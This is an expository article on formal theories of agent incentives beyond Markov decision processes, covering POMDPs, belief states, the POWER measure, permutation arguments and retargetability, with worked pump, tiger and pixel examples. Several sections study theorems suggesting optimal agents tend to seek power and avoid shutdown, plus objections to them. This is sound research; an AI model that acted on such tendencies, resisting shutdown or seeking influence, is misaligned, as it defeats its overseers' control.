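# Agent incentives beyond Markov decision processes

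## Background: Markov decision processes and what they assume

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions to score well on some objective. Its incentives are whatever it would seek, use or influence along the way if it followed the best behaviour available to it. A program that plays chess to win has an incentive to protect its queen, even though protecting the queen is not part of its objective. Researchers worked out most of the formal definitions of incentives for the Markov decision process (MDP), in which a single agent sees the whole situation and maximises a sum of rewards. Many tasks don't fit this model. An agent may see only part of what matters, forget what it saw, share its surroundings with other agents that also optimise, or have an objective that depends on how a result came about. Each of these departures removes an assumption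 that the definitions rely on, so it helps to set out the model and its assumptions separately.

### States, actions and policies

An MDP is usually defined by five parts, as in *The Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of RL Theory's online lecture notes: a set of states; a set of actions; the probability of each next state, given the current state and action; the immediate reward for taking a given action in a given state; and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so a low γ makes the agent short-sighted.

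Suppose a pump is either sound or worn, and each morning its operator decides whether to run it or repair it. The discount factor is γ = 1/2, and the following table gives the rest of the problem.

| State | Action | Reward | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Run | 10 | Sound or worn, with equal odds |
| Sound | Repair | 0 | Sound |
| Worn | Run | 1 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | 0 | Sound |

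A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or odds over actions, to whatever the agent can observe. Its value from a state is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average from there. For the policy "run when sound, repair when worn", the two values satisfy

V(sound) = 10 + ½ × [½ V(sound) + ½ V(worn)]

V(worn) = 0 + ½ × V(sound)

and the solution is V(sound) = 16, V(worn) = 8. Running the pump whatever its condition earns 14 from a sound start and 2 from a worn one. The two remaining fixed rules repair a sound pump every morning and so earn nothing from it.

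An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state, and here the only optimal policy is "run when sound, repair when worn". *Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári, 2023) includes history-dependent policies in this comparison. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes the history as the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, …, aₜ₋₁, sₜ of states and actions up to the present. When the agent does not see the states, the history contains its observations in place of them.

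### Four assumptions

The five parts of a Markov decision process don't include observations, because the agent is assumed to see the state itself. *Reinforcement Learning*, a classic survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore of how systems learn from rewards by trial and error, includes an input function between the environment and the agent, but sets it to the identity until a late section on hidden state. Without the assumption that the agent sees the state, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same, but the agent receives only observations that depend on the state.

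*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which two states both look blue to the agent, but the action that leads to the target from one is wrong in the other. Always taking the same action on seeing blue is therefore unreliable. An agent with some memory can succeed, and so can one that picks at random whenever it sees blue, since it will eventually reach the target with probability 1. Partial observability also makes optimal policies harder to compute. One can find an optimal policy for expected reward in an MDP in polynomial time, whereas the general problem for POMDPs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance.

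The Markov property gives the model its name. Given the current state and action, the odds of the next state do not depend on anything earlier:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Once the current state is known, the past does not help predict what comes next. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe this statistically as a finite set of state variables being sufficient to summarise the history. The pump would violate the Markov property if its risk of wear grew with each run since the last repair, because two pumps in the same "sound" state could then face different risks. Without the property, the environment is history-based, and the probability of the next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far. A POMDP still has a Markov state, but the agent cannot observe it directly. Kaelbling and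 colleagues also assume that the environment's probabilities stay fixed over time. They acknowledge in a footnote that this may be disappointing, because coping with a changing environment is one reason to build learning systems.

The standard objective also assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action, and that they are added up with a constant discount factor. Kaelbling and colleagues show that changing the objective can change which action is best, even in the same environment. In their example, the agent makes one choice, among three actions at the start. If only the next five steps count, the actions earn 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, they earn 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, the third is best, with 11 per step. Claims about an agent's incentives therefore need to specify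 its objective.

All three of those criteria score rewards step by step, whereas a history-dependent objective scores the whole course of events. Badings and colleagues focus on objectives in temporal logic, such as maximising the probability of reaching a target without ever entering a set of bad states. Another example is max@k, which scores k attempts at a task by the best of them. After a good result, a risky attempt could raise the score when another safe one would not, so the best behaviour depends on how earlier attempts went. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for every k of two or more, there are problems where policies that don't remember the history fall short of the best by a constant factor, even if they can use the current state, the step and the attempt number.

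The pump illustrates the same thing. Suppose the owner pays the operator for the month's best day of output, less a small charge for every repair. Repairing a worn pump is worth the charge until the pump has had one day of full output that month, after which a repair only lowers the operator's pay. The best action therefore depends on the pump's earlier output that month, not only on whether it is worn now.

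The last assumption is that nobody else in the environment optimises. Other people or machines may be present if their behaviour is fixed, because the transition probabilities can include its effects. If they choose their actions in light of what the agent does, the model becomes a stochastic game. In the two-player version that Badings and colleagues describe, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. In their example, one player can keep the game from ever reaching a target by always choosing the same action in one state, so the opponent has no winning policy from the start. How good a policy is now depends on the other player's policy, so "optimal" has no meaning for one player alone. Game theorists use an equilibrium instead, which is a set of policies in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

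These failures can also occur together, as in a partially observable stochastic game, where the players see only part of the state. Badings and colleagues describe optimal policies for such games as notoriously hard to compute.

### What an incentive is

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes incentives as secondary objectives that an agent's goal and its environment induce together. In its opening example, an agent that plays the video game Pong for points has an incentive to send the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, and to learn where those places are. Neither incentive is part of the scoring rule, but both follow from the scoring and the rules of the game, so anyone who knows these can work out the incentives without examining the agent's program.

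An incentive in this sense is a property of optimal behaviour in a problem, not of an agent's psychology, and a particular agent may be too weak or too badly trained to act on it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) likewise takes the set of optimal policies to capture the behaviour that a reward function and a discount rate incentivise. It argues that a tendency to seek power can arise from symmetries in the graph of states. Under certain conditions, an action that keeps more options open than another is optimal for at least as many reward functions. The paper measures these options with POWER, roughly the average over many reward functions of the best value attainable from a state. It is partly a response to researchers who dismiss worries about power-seeking machines as anthropomorphism.

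Some definitions test for an incentive by comparing optimal values. In the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to observe a variable if the best attainable expected utility is strictly higher when the decision can depend on that variable than when it cannot. Their running example is a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its objective and the step count from a fitness tracker as its evidence. Knowing the user's physical activity would help, but the system cannot observe it, so the step count is useful as a proxy. An estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone adds nothing, however informative it might be on its own.

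Other definitions are based on what all optimal policies have in common. In *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), there is a response incentive on a variable only if every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in that variable. Requiring this of every optimal policy matters when actions tie. If running and repairing the pump were equally good on some morning, an operator could choose between them by the weather and still behave optimally, even though nothing in the problem rewards checking the weather.

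People want to infer an agent's incentives from a model because they can do so before the agent acts. A designer who trains a system knows its objective and inputs, and can change either if the analysis reveals a problem. Everitt and colleagues open the 2021 paper with two examples. A university wants a program to predict applicants' grades without treating them differently by race or gender. The designers of a recommendation system want it to earn clicks by suiting users' interests, not by making their opinions more extreme so that their clicks are easier to predict. In both cases the unwanted behaviour might serve the objective, and it would be better to learn that from a diagram than from a deployed product. The stakes are higher when an agent might resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their theorems that agents maximising long-run average reward would generally prevent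 people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

The method is weakest where it infers the behaviour of real systems from optimal behaviour. Everitt and colleagues admitted in 2019 that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defended it as a limit that behaviour approaches as intelligence increases. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that in complicated environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though the field works to bring them closer. An incentive is therefore better evidence of the direction in which successful training pushes a system than of what that system will do.

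### Why full observation leaves nothing to find out

In a fully observed MDP, the agent knows the current state, and remembering the past as well cannot raise the optimal value. Jamieson, in slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, presents it as surprising that a fixed rule that looks only at the current state can do as well as any policy, including those that randomise, change over time and use the whole history. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) includes the same result as a lemma, with the warning that policies that use the history may do better when the Markov property fails.

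If two histories end in the same state, the same plan is best after both. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the agent's actions, so any plan has the same odds of each future outcome after either history. Rewards add up and depend only on the current state and action, so what the agent has already earned is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking of plans. The constant discount factor keeps the trade-off between sooner and later rewards the same at every step, and there are no other agents to treat this one differently because of its past. Since the agent sees the state, it can carry out the best plan without knowing which history occurred.

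So an operator who can see the pump's condition earns 16 from a sound start and would gain nothing from a maintenance log. Now suppose that the casing is opaque and that the operator knows the pump starts sound but learns of no rewards until the end. The best policy is to run the pump for two mornings, repair it on the third and repeat. The first morning earns 10. On the second, the pump is equally likely to be sound or worn, so the expected reward is 5.5, or 2.75 after discounting. The third earns nothing, and the cycle restarts on the fourth at an eighth of its original weight. The value therefore satisfies V = 10 + 2.75 + V/8, which gives about 14.57. Repairing after one run would earn 13.33, and repairing after three would earn 14.47.

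Seeing the pump's condition is thus worth about 1.43 to an operator who can't see it. The log is now useful too, because the best policy depends on how many mornings have passed since the last repair. An agent can gain from learning more about the current state only when its observation is partial.

A forecast of the chance event that determines the next state could be valuable even in an MDP, because it contains information that the current state does not. But giving the agent such a forecast changes the problem, and the forecast would have to become part of the state. The result applies to the MDP as originally defined. Turner and colleagues, whose theorems apply only to finite MDPs, note that most real tasks are partially observable.

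### Four repairs

One approach keeps the MDP and enlarges the state to include whatever the agent must keep track of, such as a probability distribution over the states it cannot see. Another ranks outcomes directly, without a Markov model, and examines which outcomes a decision procedure would favour under most settings of its goals, as in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Causal influence diagrams represent decisions, utilities and chance events as nodes in a graph. Arrows show what affects what and what the agent knows, so an analyst can look for incentives along the paths. Causal games extend these diagrams to several agents. They also distinguish changes made before the agents settle on their policies from changes made afterwards, as *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) explains.

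## Keeping the Markov model by enlarging the state

The operator of the opaque pump can't see whether the pump is sound, but can work out the probability p that it is. A repair sets p to 1. Each run halves p, because a sound pump wears out half the time and a worn one stays worn. Running the pump earns 10p + (1 − p) on average. If the operator treats p as the state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again, because the operator always knows p, and the current p and the action together determine the next p and the expected reward. Solving it gives the same policy as before (run at p = 1 and p = ½, repair at p = ¼) and the same value, 14.57.

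If analysts can convert every non-Markov problem to an MDP by enlarging the state, they can apply the existing definitions of incentives and don't need new ones.

### Beliefs and histories as states

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the conversion for any POMDP. The agent keeps a belief state b, which gives the probability b(s) of each hidden state s in light of the history. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

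b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

Here T is the probability of moving from s to s′, O is the probability of observing o on arrival in s′, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Once the agent has its belief, further data about the past would not help it to predict the hidden state or to earn more. The beliefs can therefore serve as the states of a fully observed "belief MDP". The actions stay the same, and the odds of moving from b to b′ are the odds of an observation that turns b into b′. The reward for an action is its average over the hidden states:

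ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

This reward, ρ, is the true expected reward, because an agent that updates correctly holds beliefs that match the true odds. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that it looks strange, since the agent seems to earn it merely for believing that it is somewhere good, but an optimal policy for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original problem.

When an environment has no hidden Markov state, or none that anyone can specify, the history itself can be the state. After history h and action a, the next state is the longer history hao with probability Pr(o | h, a), where o is the observation. The Markov property holds trivially because the state includes the whole past. Enlarging the state also handles objectives that depend on the past. For the operator who earns a bonus for the month's best day, the state must include the date and the best output so far. In the extreme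 case, the state is the full history, and a utility over whole histories becomes a reward on the last state.

Summaries of the past other than the belief and the full history can also serve as the state. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call a summary an information state if the summary and the action determine both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary as well as the full history would. An agent that acts on an information state can do as well as the best policy that uses the full history. The belief is an information state, but some machine-repair problems have simpler ones. In the pump example, the number of mornings since the last repair is enough. A fixed window of recent observations is generally not an information state.

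There is a strong case for enlarging the state, because a proper conversion preserves the optimal values and policies that the definitions of an incentive depend on. It also brings the search for information into the same framework. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gain information. Most actions do some of both. For example, a robot that drives into a wall also learns that it was in a dead end.

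### The tiger problem

Their main example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After it opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

The agent's belief is a single number, the probability q that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 10q − 100(1 − q), not counting earlier penalties for listening.

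| Reports so far | q | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left, left, left | 0.995 | +9.4 |

After two agreeing reports, Bayes' rule gives q = 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.970. Contradictory reports cancel, so q depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

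When only one step remains, the agent should listen unless it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, because opening a door on weaker evidence has an expected reward below the −1 for listening. With two steps left, it does at least as well to listen first, because opening a door would move the tiger and leave the agent with no information about its location for the last step. When the game continues indefinitely and the agent discounts later rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues find that it should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. That takes about 2.7 listens on average and yields an average reward of about 4.0 per round. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the average reward to about 5.2 per round, but it would take about 4.2 listens and so delay every later round. If the accuracy of listening falls to 65%, the agent needs a lead of five.

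The optimal agent gives up some reward to listen, even though listening has no effect on the tiger. In the belief MDP, this is because listening moves the agent to states from which it can expect more reward. The optimal value is a convex function of the belief, and the beliefs that may follow an observation average out to the belief before it, so information obtained without giving up reward never lowers the expected value. The belief MDP thus turns an incentive to find something out into an incentive to reach certain states, a kind of incentive that definitions for MDPs cover.

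### POWER

If being well informed is just a good position to be in, a general measure of good positions should apply to it. The measure POWER, by Turner and colleagues, is the obvious candidate. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that most later theorems about power-seeking build on their model. Its reward functions assign a reward to each state, and D is a distribution over such functions:

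POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the highest value attainable from s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over already being in s. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining value into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a machine starts in Standby. It can switch to Off, where it remains forever, or go to either of two work sites, A and B, and then move freely between them. It can't return to Standby. Let each state's reward be an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. From Off the machine can only collect Off's reward, so its POWER there is the average draw, 1/2. From A it can settle at whichever site has the higher reward, so its POWER there is 2/3, because the larger of two draws averages 2/3. From Standby it can choose the best of three states, so its POWER there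 is 3/4. If it had to return to A after each visit to B, its POWER at A would be (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 when γ is 1/2.

These numbers depend on D. A distribution that always puts all the reward on Off would give Off the highest POWER. To avoid relying on one choice of D, Turner and colleagues compare every distribution with its permutations, which reassign the same rewards to different states. They count an inequality as true for "most" distributions if, for every distribution, at least as many of its permutations satisfy the inequality as satisfy the reverse.

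In the machine's case, three different rewards can be assigned to Off, A and B in six ways. Off gets the largest reward in two of them and a work site gets it in four, so the optimal policy avoids Off in four of the six cases. The proof doesn't require listing the cases, because swapping the rewards of Off and A turns every reward function that favours Off into one that favours working. No two such functions turn into the same one, so functions that favour Off can never be in the majority.

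The 2021 theorem extends this argument from single states to sets of options. Each policy produces a pattern of visits, which is the expected discounted number of visits to each state. For most reward functions, one action leads to at least as much POWER as another, and is optimal at least as often, if two conditions hold. The patterns available after the first action must include a relabelled copy of those available after the second, and the agent must be able to reach the states in question only through those two actions. The theorem's companion result is that agents that maximise long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular state where they could remain forever. A shutdown state is usually modelled as one of these.

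The theorem does not apply when neither set of options contains a copy of the other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds a similar limit in a more abstract setting, showing that in many situations the agent's options can't be ranked by any notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal. Even when POWER does rank the options, choosing the one with more POWER may not be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going to the state with more POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is a mean, which a few very large gains can raise, while counting the reward functions that favor each state is more like taking a median, since the size of each gain doesn't matter.

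### Rewards on beliefs

Applying POWER to a belief MDP raises a difficulty about size and a more serious one about rewards. The theorems cover finite MDPs, but a POMDP generally converts to an MDP with infinitely many states, as Badings and colleagues note. Every distribution may then have infinitely many permutations, so "at least as many" has no clear meaning without a rule for comparing infinite sets. A fixed time limit solves this problem because only finitely many beliefs can then be reached from a given starting belief.

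A time limit doesn't help with the rewards. Suppose an agent holds an envelope containing a red or a blue card, with equal probability. It can look inside but can't change the card, and its reward depends only on the colour. The belief MDP has three states: unsure, certain of red and certain of blue. The reward in the unsure state must be the average of the other two, so looking doesn't change the agent's expected reward. POWER is 1/2 in all three states, as it should be for an agent that can't affect its reward.

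However, POWER calculations often draw each state's reward independently. If the three belief states are treated this way, the agent does better by looking when the average reward of the two certain states exceeds that of the unsure state, and by staying ignorant otherwise. This raises the POWER of the unsure state to 31/48, or about 0.65. The extra 0.15 comes from goals that reward knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, which a reward that depends only on the card's colour cannot do.

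The remedy is to draw rewards for the hidden states and let the belief average them:

POWER_D(b, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_{R∼D}[V*_R(b, γ) − Σₛ b(s) R(s)]

In this version, information adds POWER only where it can improve a choice. For example, suppose an agent faces two unmarked doors, one leading permanently to place A and the other to place B, and the two places have independent uniform rewards. If the agent knows the rewards but not which door leads where, its POWER is 1/2. A report on the doors that is right 85% of the time raises this to 0.62, and certainty raises it to 2/3.

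Turner and colleagues left partial observability to future work, but the core of their argument still applies to this corrected measure. Optimal value still comes from multiplying rewards by expected visits and choosing the best available pattern of visits. The visits are now to hidden states, and the agent can choose only among policies that use its belief. If the patterns available from one belief include a relabelled copy of those available from another, swapping the labels works as before. The analyst has to keep the hidden states in the model because a graph of belief states alone doesn't show which rewards are legitimate.

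### States that never recur

Histories cause a different problem. Some proposals for limiting an agent's side effects penalise it for losing access to states it could otherwise have reached. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, but stepping left makes no state unreachable, because the agent can step back. Turner and colleagues also use the example of a vase. Their theorem suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately, since that would strictly reduce the available options.

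In a history model, every state is longer than the one before, so the agent can't return to an earlier state. Suppose k actions are available at each step and each can lead to the same number of observations. Taking one action cuts off all the histories that continue with the other k − 1. A step to the left therefore rules out exactly as many histories as breaking the vase, so the penalty no longer distinguishes them. Several results about POWER also no longer apply. For example, two states that can reach each other in one step have nearly equal POWER when γ is close to 1, but no two histories can reach each other. The agent also can't stay in one history forever, so the result about long-run average reward has no shutdown state to apply to.

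A designer can restore the distinction by grouping histories, for instance by asking whether the agent can still reach any history that ends with an intact vase. The groups then serve the same purpose as the old state space, but the designer has to choose them because the history model doesn't provide them.

Belief states are a less extreme case because they can recur. The tiger agent returns to q = 0.5 after two contradictory reports. But an agent that has looked in the envelope can never be unsure of the card again, so a reachability penalty on belief states would count learning a permanent fact as damage. Here too, the penalty makes sense only if it is defined on the hidden states.

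### The unrolling argument

An objection to POWER relies on the same feature of histories. We can add a log of all the actions so far to the state of any deterministic MDP that has the same number of actions in every state. The log affects nothing else, but different sequences of actions now always lead to different states. The states therefore form a tree with the same number of branches at every point, so the subtree below each state has the same shape. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, POWER is the same in every state, including those after shutdown.

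Suppose the machine has two buttons in every state. At site A they mean "stay" and "go to B", and in Off neither does anything. With one step to go, the machine's expected reward is 2/3 from A, where it can choose the larger of two draws, and 1/2 from Off, where it gets only one. Once the state includes the log, the two buttons in Off lead to different states, because the log records which one the machine pressed. Each of these states has its own reward, so the expected reward from Off is also 2/3.

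Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion without a log. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave. Each state in it stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every option available outside, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Suppose the machine maximises long-run average reward and Off consists of n connected states. The state with the highest reward then belongs to Off in n/(n + 2) of the permutations, which is one third when n is 1 and 98% when n is 98.

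Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could deal with resistance to shutdown by giving them a Dreamland to enter. If a sophisticated agent would recognise that all those states are much the same and value them similarly, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but accepting it means giving up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

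### Whether the agent's interface fixes the state

The main reply is that analysts aren't free to divide states as they please. The encodings of a trained agent's inputs and actions, together with the way the environment works, determine the MDP. If a program that plays Pac-Man receives the game screen as input, and every defeat by a given ghost produces the same final screen, the defeat is one state. Describing it as a million states would misstate the program's input. It would also be odd for the world to contain a log of the agent's actions that continued after the agent was destroyed. A security camera, for instance, would record no further actions after that.

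The goals that made sense in the original MDP don't depend on the log, so each gives the same reward to "Off, first button" and "Off, second button". If one carries the original distribution of rewards over to the unrolled model, the value of Off drops back to 1/2 and optimal behaviour is the same as before. POWER becomes equal everywhere only if one also draws new, independent rewards for states that differ only in the log, which is the same mistake as giving independent rewards to beliefs.

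The reply succeeds for a fully observed system with a known interface. The interface is an engineering choice, and anyone who knows it can determine whether shutdown is one state or many. There may be several reasonable ways to build the agent, with finer or coarser inputs, but the theory can make a separate prediction for each.

This approach works less well under partial observability, where the interface fixes the observations but not the state. After three reports in the tiger problem, there are eight possible histories but only four possible beliefs, because the order of the reports doesn't matter. The history, the belief, or the difference between the numbers of left and right reports can each serve as the state, so requiring that the agent be able to act optimally doesn't determine which to use. With independent rewards on each state, however, POWER would depend on which one the analyst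 picked. Sinha and Mahajan add that the belief depends on a model of the environment. A learning system without such a model can't compute the belief and must act on some other summary of its past. Knowing the system's inputs and outputs is then not enough to identify its states.

In other cases the interface identifies a state, but the result is unhelpful. For example, a sales program might take the entire conversation so far as its input and be able to go on adding text whatever the customer does. Its states then form a regular tree, and POWER is the same in all of them. Defenders of the theory can accept this result, since most reward functions over transcripts don't favour any particular kind of text. But the program's designers would reward it for the money customers pay, and under that goal some texts could be far more useful than others, including texts that gave the program influence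 over people or machines. POWER doesn't reflect this difference because it averages over goals that nobody would choose.

The dispute therefore depends on which goals are likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition of "most" counts all permutations equally, although some may be more likely in practice. Thorstad argues that an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them, so the permutations matter only if training could easily have produced them instead. Giving more weight to simple goals might restore the preference for avoiding Off even in the logged machine, because few simple goals depend on which dead button it pressed. But that conclusion would depend on the weights, which neither the graph of states nor the interface determines.

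## Dropping the Markov model and ranking outcomes directly

Analysts who enlarge the state must still decide what counts as one, and measures such as POWER depend on their choice. The theory can instead leave out states. The analyst lists the outcomes the agent could bring about, notes which remain reachable after each first action, and asks which action leads to the best outcome under most ways of valuing the outcomes.

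Alex Turner, the first author of the theorems about POWER, came to this approach soon after proving them. His post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* (2021) still lists full observation among the theorems' assumptions, but remarks that it is surprisingly easy to remove. In August 2021 he removed it and argued that the theorems had never been about MDPs. They apply whenever an agent chooses from finitely many lotteries over outcomes, assigns each outcome a utility and maximises expected utility. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability xᵢ for each, and if outcome i has utility uᵢ, the lottery's expected utility is

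x · u = Σᵢ xᵢ uᵢ

Every policy produces a lottery over outcomes, even when the agent sees only part of the state. In that case the agent must base its actions on its observations, which limits the lotteries it can produce, but the calculation is otherwise the same. An outcome can be a final state, an object the agent acquires or a complete history. Utilities over histories don't have to be sums of rewards, so they can also represent objectives that no fixed reward expresses.

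### The permutation argument

In an example from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Pac-Man dies to a ghost if he goes left, and can finish with either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. If death has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, going left is optimal. Swapping death's utility with that of either fruit makes that fruit the best outcome, so going right becomes optimal.

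As with the machine that could switch to Off, each swap turns different utility functions into different ones. The two swaps also never produce the same function, because one makes the cherry best and the other makes the apple best. So every utility function that favours death has two variants that favour survival, and it shares them with no other function that favours death.

The argument extends to larger sets of options. If the options after one action contain n separate copies of the options after another, then for every utility function, the first action is at least as good under at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations. *The More Power At Stake* calls this a scaling law. With 2 ways to die and 51 ways to live, there are 25 complete copies, so the bound is 25/26. The post conjectures that the bound could be 51/53. This holds when the outcomes are certain and their utilities all differ,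 because the highest utility falls on each of the 53 outcomes equally often.

The law compares each utility function only with its own permutations, so it does not require utility functions to be picked at random. It does yield a probability if the outcomes' utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution. As Turner and colleagues note, permuting the outcomes leaves such a distribution unchanged, so a claim about most of its permutations is a claim about the distribution itself. In the Pac-Man example, if ties have probability zero, death is then the best outcome with probability 1/3.

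When actions lead to uncertain results, the argument works only if the lotteries have matching probabilities. Suppose one action leads to X or Y with equal odds and another leads to Z for certain. No relabelling of outcomes turns an even gamble into a certainty, so neither set of options contains a copy of the other. If one outcome is worth 10 and the others nothing, the gamble is better in two of the three possible assignments. If two outcomes are worth 10 and one is worth nothing, the certain outcome is better in two of the three. The action that is better under most permutations therefore depends on the utilities. This means the theorem isn't guaranteed to apply without full observation, because agents with partial information often face lotteries whose probabilities don't match.

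### Losing control of four pixels

Turner's main example avoids this problem by having no chance events. An agent watches an image through a webcam and acts for 50 steps. At each step it must flip one pixel between black and white, and then it sees the new image. If it flips pixel 1 first, the image freezes after that flip and the agent's later choices have no effect. After any other first choice, it keeps control to the end. With a 2 × 2 image, the agent has four choices at each step, and we can compare starting with pixel 2 to starting with pixel 1.

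Suppose first that utility depends on the observation history, which here is the sequence of 50 images. Starting with pixel 1 allows only one such sequence. Starting with pixel 2 leaves 49 choices among four pixels, and each choice produces a different next image, so the number of possible sequences is

4⁴⁹ = 2⁹⁸ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁹

A permutation can swap the utility of the frozen sequence with that of any of these. Therefore, for every utility function over observation histories, starting with pixel 2 is at least as good under all but about one in 3.2 × 10²⁹ of the permutations.

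If utility depends on the agent's choices as well as the images, each sequence of choices counts as a different history. The agent still makes 49 choices after the image freezes, so 4⁴⁹ histories start with pixel 1, and as many start with pixel 2. We can pair each history that starts with pixel 1 with one that starts with pixel 2 and swap the utilities within every pair. This turns each utility function that favours pixel 1 into one that favours pixel 2, and vice versa, so there are equally many of each. Optimal actions have no common pattern across these utility functions, and Turner compares them to random twitching. If all the utilities differ, keeping control is still optimal under three quarters of the permutations, but only because three of the four possible first actions keep control.

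If utility depends only on the final image and whether it is frozen, the agent has far fewer outcomes to choose from. This corresponds to an MDP in which the agent stays in its final state forever and maximises average reward. The state must include the step number and whether the image is frozen. Turner counted all 16 possible images as reachable for an agent that keeps control, which gives a share of 16/17. But the agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step, so after 50 steps the number of pixels that differ from the starting image is always even. Only 8 images meet this condition, so the correct share is 8/9. The following table assumes that all outcomes have different utilities.

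| Utility depends on | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Share of permutations favouring pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹/(4⁴⁹ + 1) |
| Actions and observations | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1/2 |
| Final state | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |

The agent has the same abilities in all three cases, but the shares differ because each kind of utility function counts different things as distinct outcomes. With observation histories, everything the agent does after the freeze counts as one outcome, while each sequence of live images counts separately. Adding the actions splits the frozen outcome into as many parts as there are live histories, much as the log of actions did in the unrolling argument. With final states, live histories that end in the same image count as one outcome, and an average of about 4 × 10²⁸ histories end in each reachable image. A longer run would bring the share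 for observation histories even closer to 1, but would leave the others at 1/2 and 8/9.

Small changes to the equipment can therefore change the result. Suppose the webcam also showed a light indicating the agent's last choice, and the light kept working after the image froze. The observations would then record the actions, and the tendency to keep control would disappear even for utilities over observations. The tendency would remain if the light stopped working when the image froze.

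The argument also applies when the agent loses only some control. If a first action left the agent able to flip only two of the pixels, it would then have 2⁴⁹ (about 5.6 × 10¹⁴) possible observation histories. An agent with full control has 4⁴⁹ histories, which contain 2⁴⁹ separate copies of this smaller set, so all but about one in 5.6 × 10¹⁴ permutations would favour full control.

### Retargetability

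So far the agent has been a perfect maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli drop this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They describe any decision-making process by a function f(X | θ), which gives the probability that the process produces an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter could be a utility function, a reward function used in training, or some other setting.

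Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let φ·θ be the parameter after a permutation φ has rearranged its entries. The process is retargetable from A to B if a single φ satisfies the following condition for every θ:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ)

Whenever the process favours A, the same permutation of θ makes it favour B, so at least as many permutations of any θ favour B as favour A. If n permutations each do this, their results never coincide, and those results are all allowed values of the parameter, then at least n times as many permutations favour B as favour A. The proof is the same count of swaps as before, with a general process in place of the maximiser.

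Three procedures for choosing between the ghost, the cherry and the apple show why optimality isn't needed. A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility, a minimiser picks the lowest, and a satisficer picks at random among those with a utility of at least 3.

| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Ghost | Apple | Ghost or cherry |
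| 10, 0, 5 | Ghost | Cherry | Ghost or apple |
| 5, 10, 0 | Cherry | Apple | Ghost or cherry |
| 5, 0, 10 | Apple | Cherry | Ghost or apple |
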